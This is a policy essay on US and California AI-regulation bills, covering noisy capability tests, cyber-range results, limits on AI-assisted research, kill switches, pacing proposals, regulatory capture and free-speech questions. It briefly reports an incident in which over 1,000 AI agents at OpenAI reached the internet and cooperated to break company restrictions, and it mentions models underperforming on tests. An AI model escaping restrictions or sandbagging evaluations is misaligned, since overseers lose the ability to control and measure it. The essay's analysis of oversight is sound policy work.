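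Chance can also affect whether a model is banned. Suppose a law bans models that solve at least 70% of a set of 50 hacking tasks, and a model would solve 65% of such tasks on average. It has a 28% chance of scoring 70% or more and being banned. With 500 tasks the chance falls to about 1%, but realistic tasks can take experts days to build, so large sets are expensive. A model that would solve 75% on average has a 16% chance of scoring under the limit on 50 tasks. If its developer is allowed five separate attempts, the chance of getting at least one such score is 59%.

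The rule therefore has to set the number of attempts and specify who gets the benefit of the doubt. In a prosecution under H.R. 10538, the developer would get it. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, the regulator could withhold approval until the evidence improved. This makes licensing better suited to noisy measurements, but it also lets a cautious official hold back a harmless model indefinitely.

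Scores can also be too low because testers put too little effort into drawing out a model's abilities, or because the model performed below its ability.

Even a good test may become too easy. Britain's AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks like the one Kimi K3 attacked. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended range. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that both models had taken over its hardest range in every completed run, without human help. That network was hardened, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

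A ban on any model able to beat the hardest range would have covered no models in spring and two leading products by December. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after a wait more than twice that long. The range is also no longer much use for measuring growth in capability, because two models that beat it every time get the same score even if one is far better.

A defendant facing dissolution could also challenge the result in court. The test had no active defenders, AISI ran it with the models' safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The defendant would emphasize the setup error in particular. The result still matters, and AISI considers it support for OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability.

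A regulator could keep its tests secret and continually replace them so that developers couldn't train for them. S. 2938 provides for classified testing, which is sensible for a programme that only collects information. But secret tests would again raise the problem of fair notice if they were used to enforce a ban, because developers couldn't check their models against them before risking a penalty.

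The bills also differ on who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers. Competition might produce better tests, but it might also reward lenient verifiers, since a developer subject to a capability limit would want a low score and would choose which verifier to hire.

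The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a similar plan and points out that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. It adds that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every release. CAISI would have to grow a great deal to place evaluators inside every major laboratory, as the SAFE AI Act plans. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

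### Limiting growth inside a laboratory

Developers use their newest models for research long before releasing them to the public. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on unapproved deployment would not stop a developer from using a model internally. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well, and would let CAISI demand "meaningful human oversight" of research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

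Measuring a rate of growth is harder than measuring ability, because it needs two readings and both contain errors. Suppose CAISI measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and each reading may be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the true length doubles, the measured change could be anything from a slight fall to a 4.5-fold rise. Limits on inputs, such as the computing power used for research, are easier to check. The draft also has the company "specify" the bounds it must obey, so those bounds could be too generous unless CAISI can reject them.

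The best evidence that outsiders can measure how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

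Readers can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company whose rate of progress may soon have legal consequences. Government evaluators bound by secrecy could use such evidence without publishing it, which is a good argument for putting them inside laboratories. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a regulator shouldn't rely on companies' reports about themselves.

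Stopping work that has gone too far is technically easier. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require all developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a similar ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a model, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But a halt system helps only once someone notices a problem and gives the order, so it would not have shortened the delay in an incident that Sanders's office describes. In that incident, disclosed in July, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

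Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a delay instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The company could go on working with its older models in the meantime, so it would lose less than the full wait. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one does, then

time lost = wait × (1 − 1/*k*).

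If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait adds 45 days, so a successor that would have taken 120 days takes 165. If the new model speeds research up tenfold and could otherwise have produced its successor in 30 days, the wait adds 81 days, and the successor takes 111, nearly four times as long. So the proposal would slow progress only modestly while AI is moderately useful for research, but greatly if progress became explosive, which is when people most want time to react.

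Its weak point is the phrase "much stronger". A company could introduce five models in a row, each only 20% better than the last by some measure, and end up with one about two and a half times as good as the model it started with. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed letting only older models do AI research. Inspectors could then check a model's date, which is much easier to establish than a difference in ability. But they would still have to separate AI research from a software company's other work, which is difficult because an engineer could ask the newest model to speed up a payment system and reuse the answer in training code, or read the model's suggestion and type it in by hand.

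Inspectors could monitor AI research more easily than officials can police human ideas, because an AI system that does research runs on the company's machines. The company can log every request and answer, and evaluators can search the logs. It would be harder to tell whether human supervision is "meaningful". If AI agents proposed 2,000 changes to a laboratory's code each day and five people each spent eight hours reviewing them, each change would get an average of 72 seconds, and the reviewers would sign off on every change without understanding most of them.

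California may try these ideas before Congress does. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 7 December 2026. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in research. It could also lead to speed limits and absolute limits on ability, which the government would adjust over time. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says that a year ago the risk of bad or overly aggressive implementation would have ruled out supporting it.

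None of the three newer federal bills would override stronger state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a September draft in the Senate would have overridden them, but the talks behind it had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Foreign rivals and friendly regulators

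President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was well ahead of China. On that view, an American limit would only give China the lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls against countries that do not pause.

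How much of their lead American laboratories would lose under a legal limit depends on how long the limit lasts. A year's pause would be about four times as long as the lead Raschka measured over the best Chinese open-weight model. A 90-day wait for each new generation would take up a sizeable part of that lead each time, although the laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. But some foreign progress may come from distilling American models, in which case slower American progress would slow foreign developers too.

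Supporters of a ban also reject the idea of a race, arguing that a country wins nothing by being first to build a superintelligence nobody can control. This is a good answer to people who share the fear of losing control, but it won't persuade an official who expects the technology to stay controllable. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He has separately urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach a verifiable agreement.

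People on both sides worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that bind them. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A large company can pay for evaluators and lawyers and withstand a 90-day delay more easily than a new rival can. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by varying developers' duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

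Safety groups fear that AI companies will get rules that are too weak. In a letter published in September by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, a coalition asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. A month later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic admitted that a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite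 it.

The draft makes the fear of weak rules more plausible than the fear of a plot against small competitors, since only a few companies can afford to train frontier models anyway. Still, the companies know more about these systems than anyone else, and a regulator that refused to listen to them would write worse rules. Companies themselves have supported placing independent monitors inside the laboratories, and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require such monitors in every laboratory.

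### Whether limits on AI research restrict speech

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require government permission to publish. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules succeeded on this ground. Courts would probably strike down a law that made researchers seek approval before publishing a training method for the same reason, unless the government could show an exceptional danger.

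S. 2938 counts the release of an open model as deployment, so a developer outside its programme could not lawfully publish the model's weights. Courts have treated source code as expression because programmers read it and learn from it. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of them that way. A court might therefore see the file mainly as a working machine, although researchers do study published weights and would argue that the ban stops them from sharing their results.

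Training and internal use involve even less speech. A training run uses electricity and chips, and an AI agent that privately rewrites a laboratory's code publishes nothing. In a 1968 case about burning draft cards, the Supreme Court held that the government may regulate partly expressive conduct if the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts expression no more than necessary. A waiting period before a new model may do AI research could plausibly pass that test. The companies would object that researchers work out what they want to say by running experiments, but laws already restrict experiments with dangerous pathogens without forbidding anyone to discuss biology.

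Licensing the release of a hosted model falls between these cases, because customers use it to write and to get information. Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers. If they decide that it protects them, the procedure for blocking a release will matter as much as the standard. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Anthropic's draft comes close to that procedure by making the government prove its case in court. That requirement angered safety advocates, but it might help a blocking power survive a First Amendment challenge, though a judge's approval wouldn't have to depend on a standard as demanding as imminent catastrophe.
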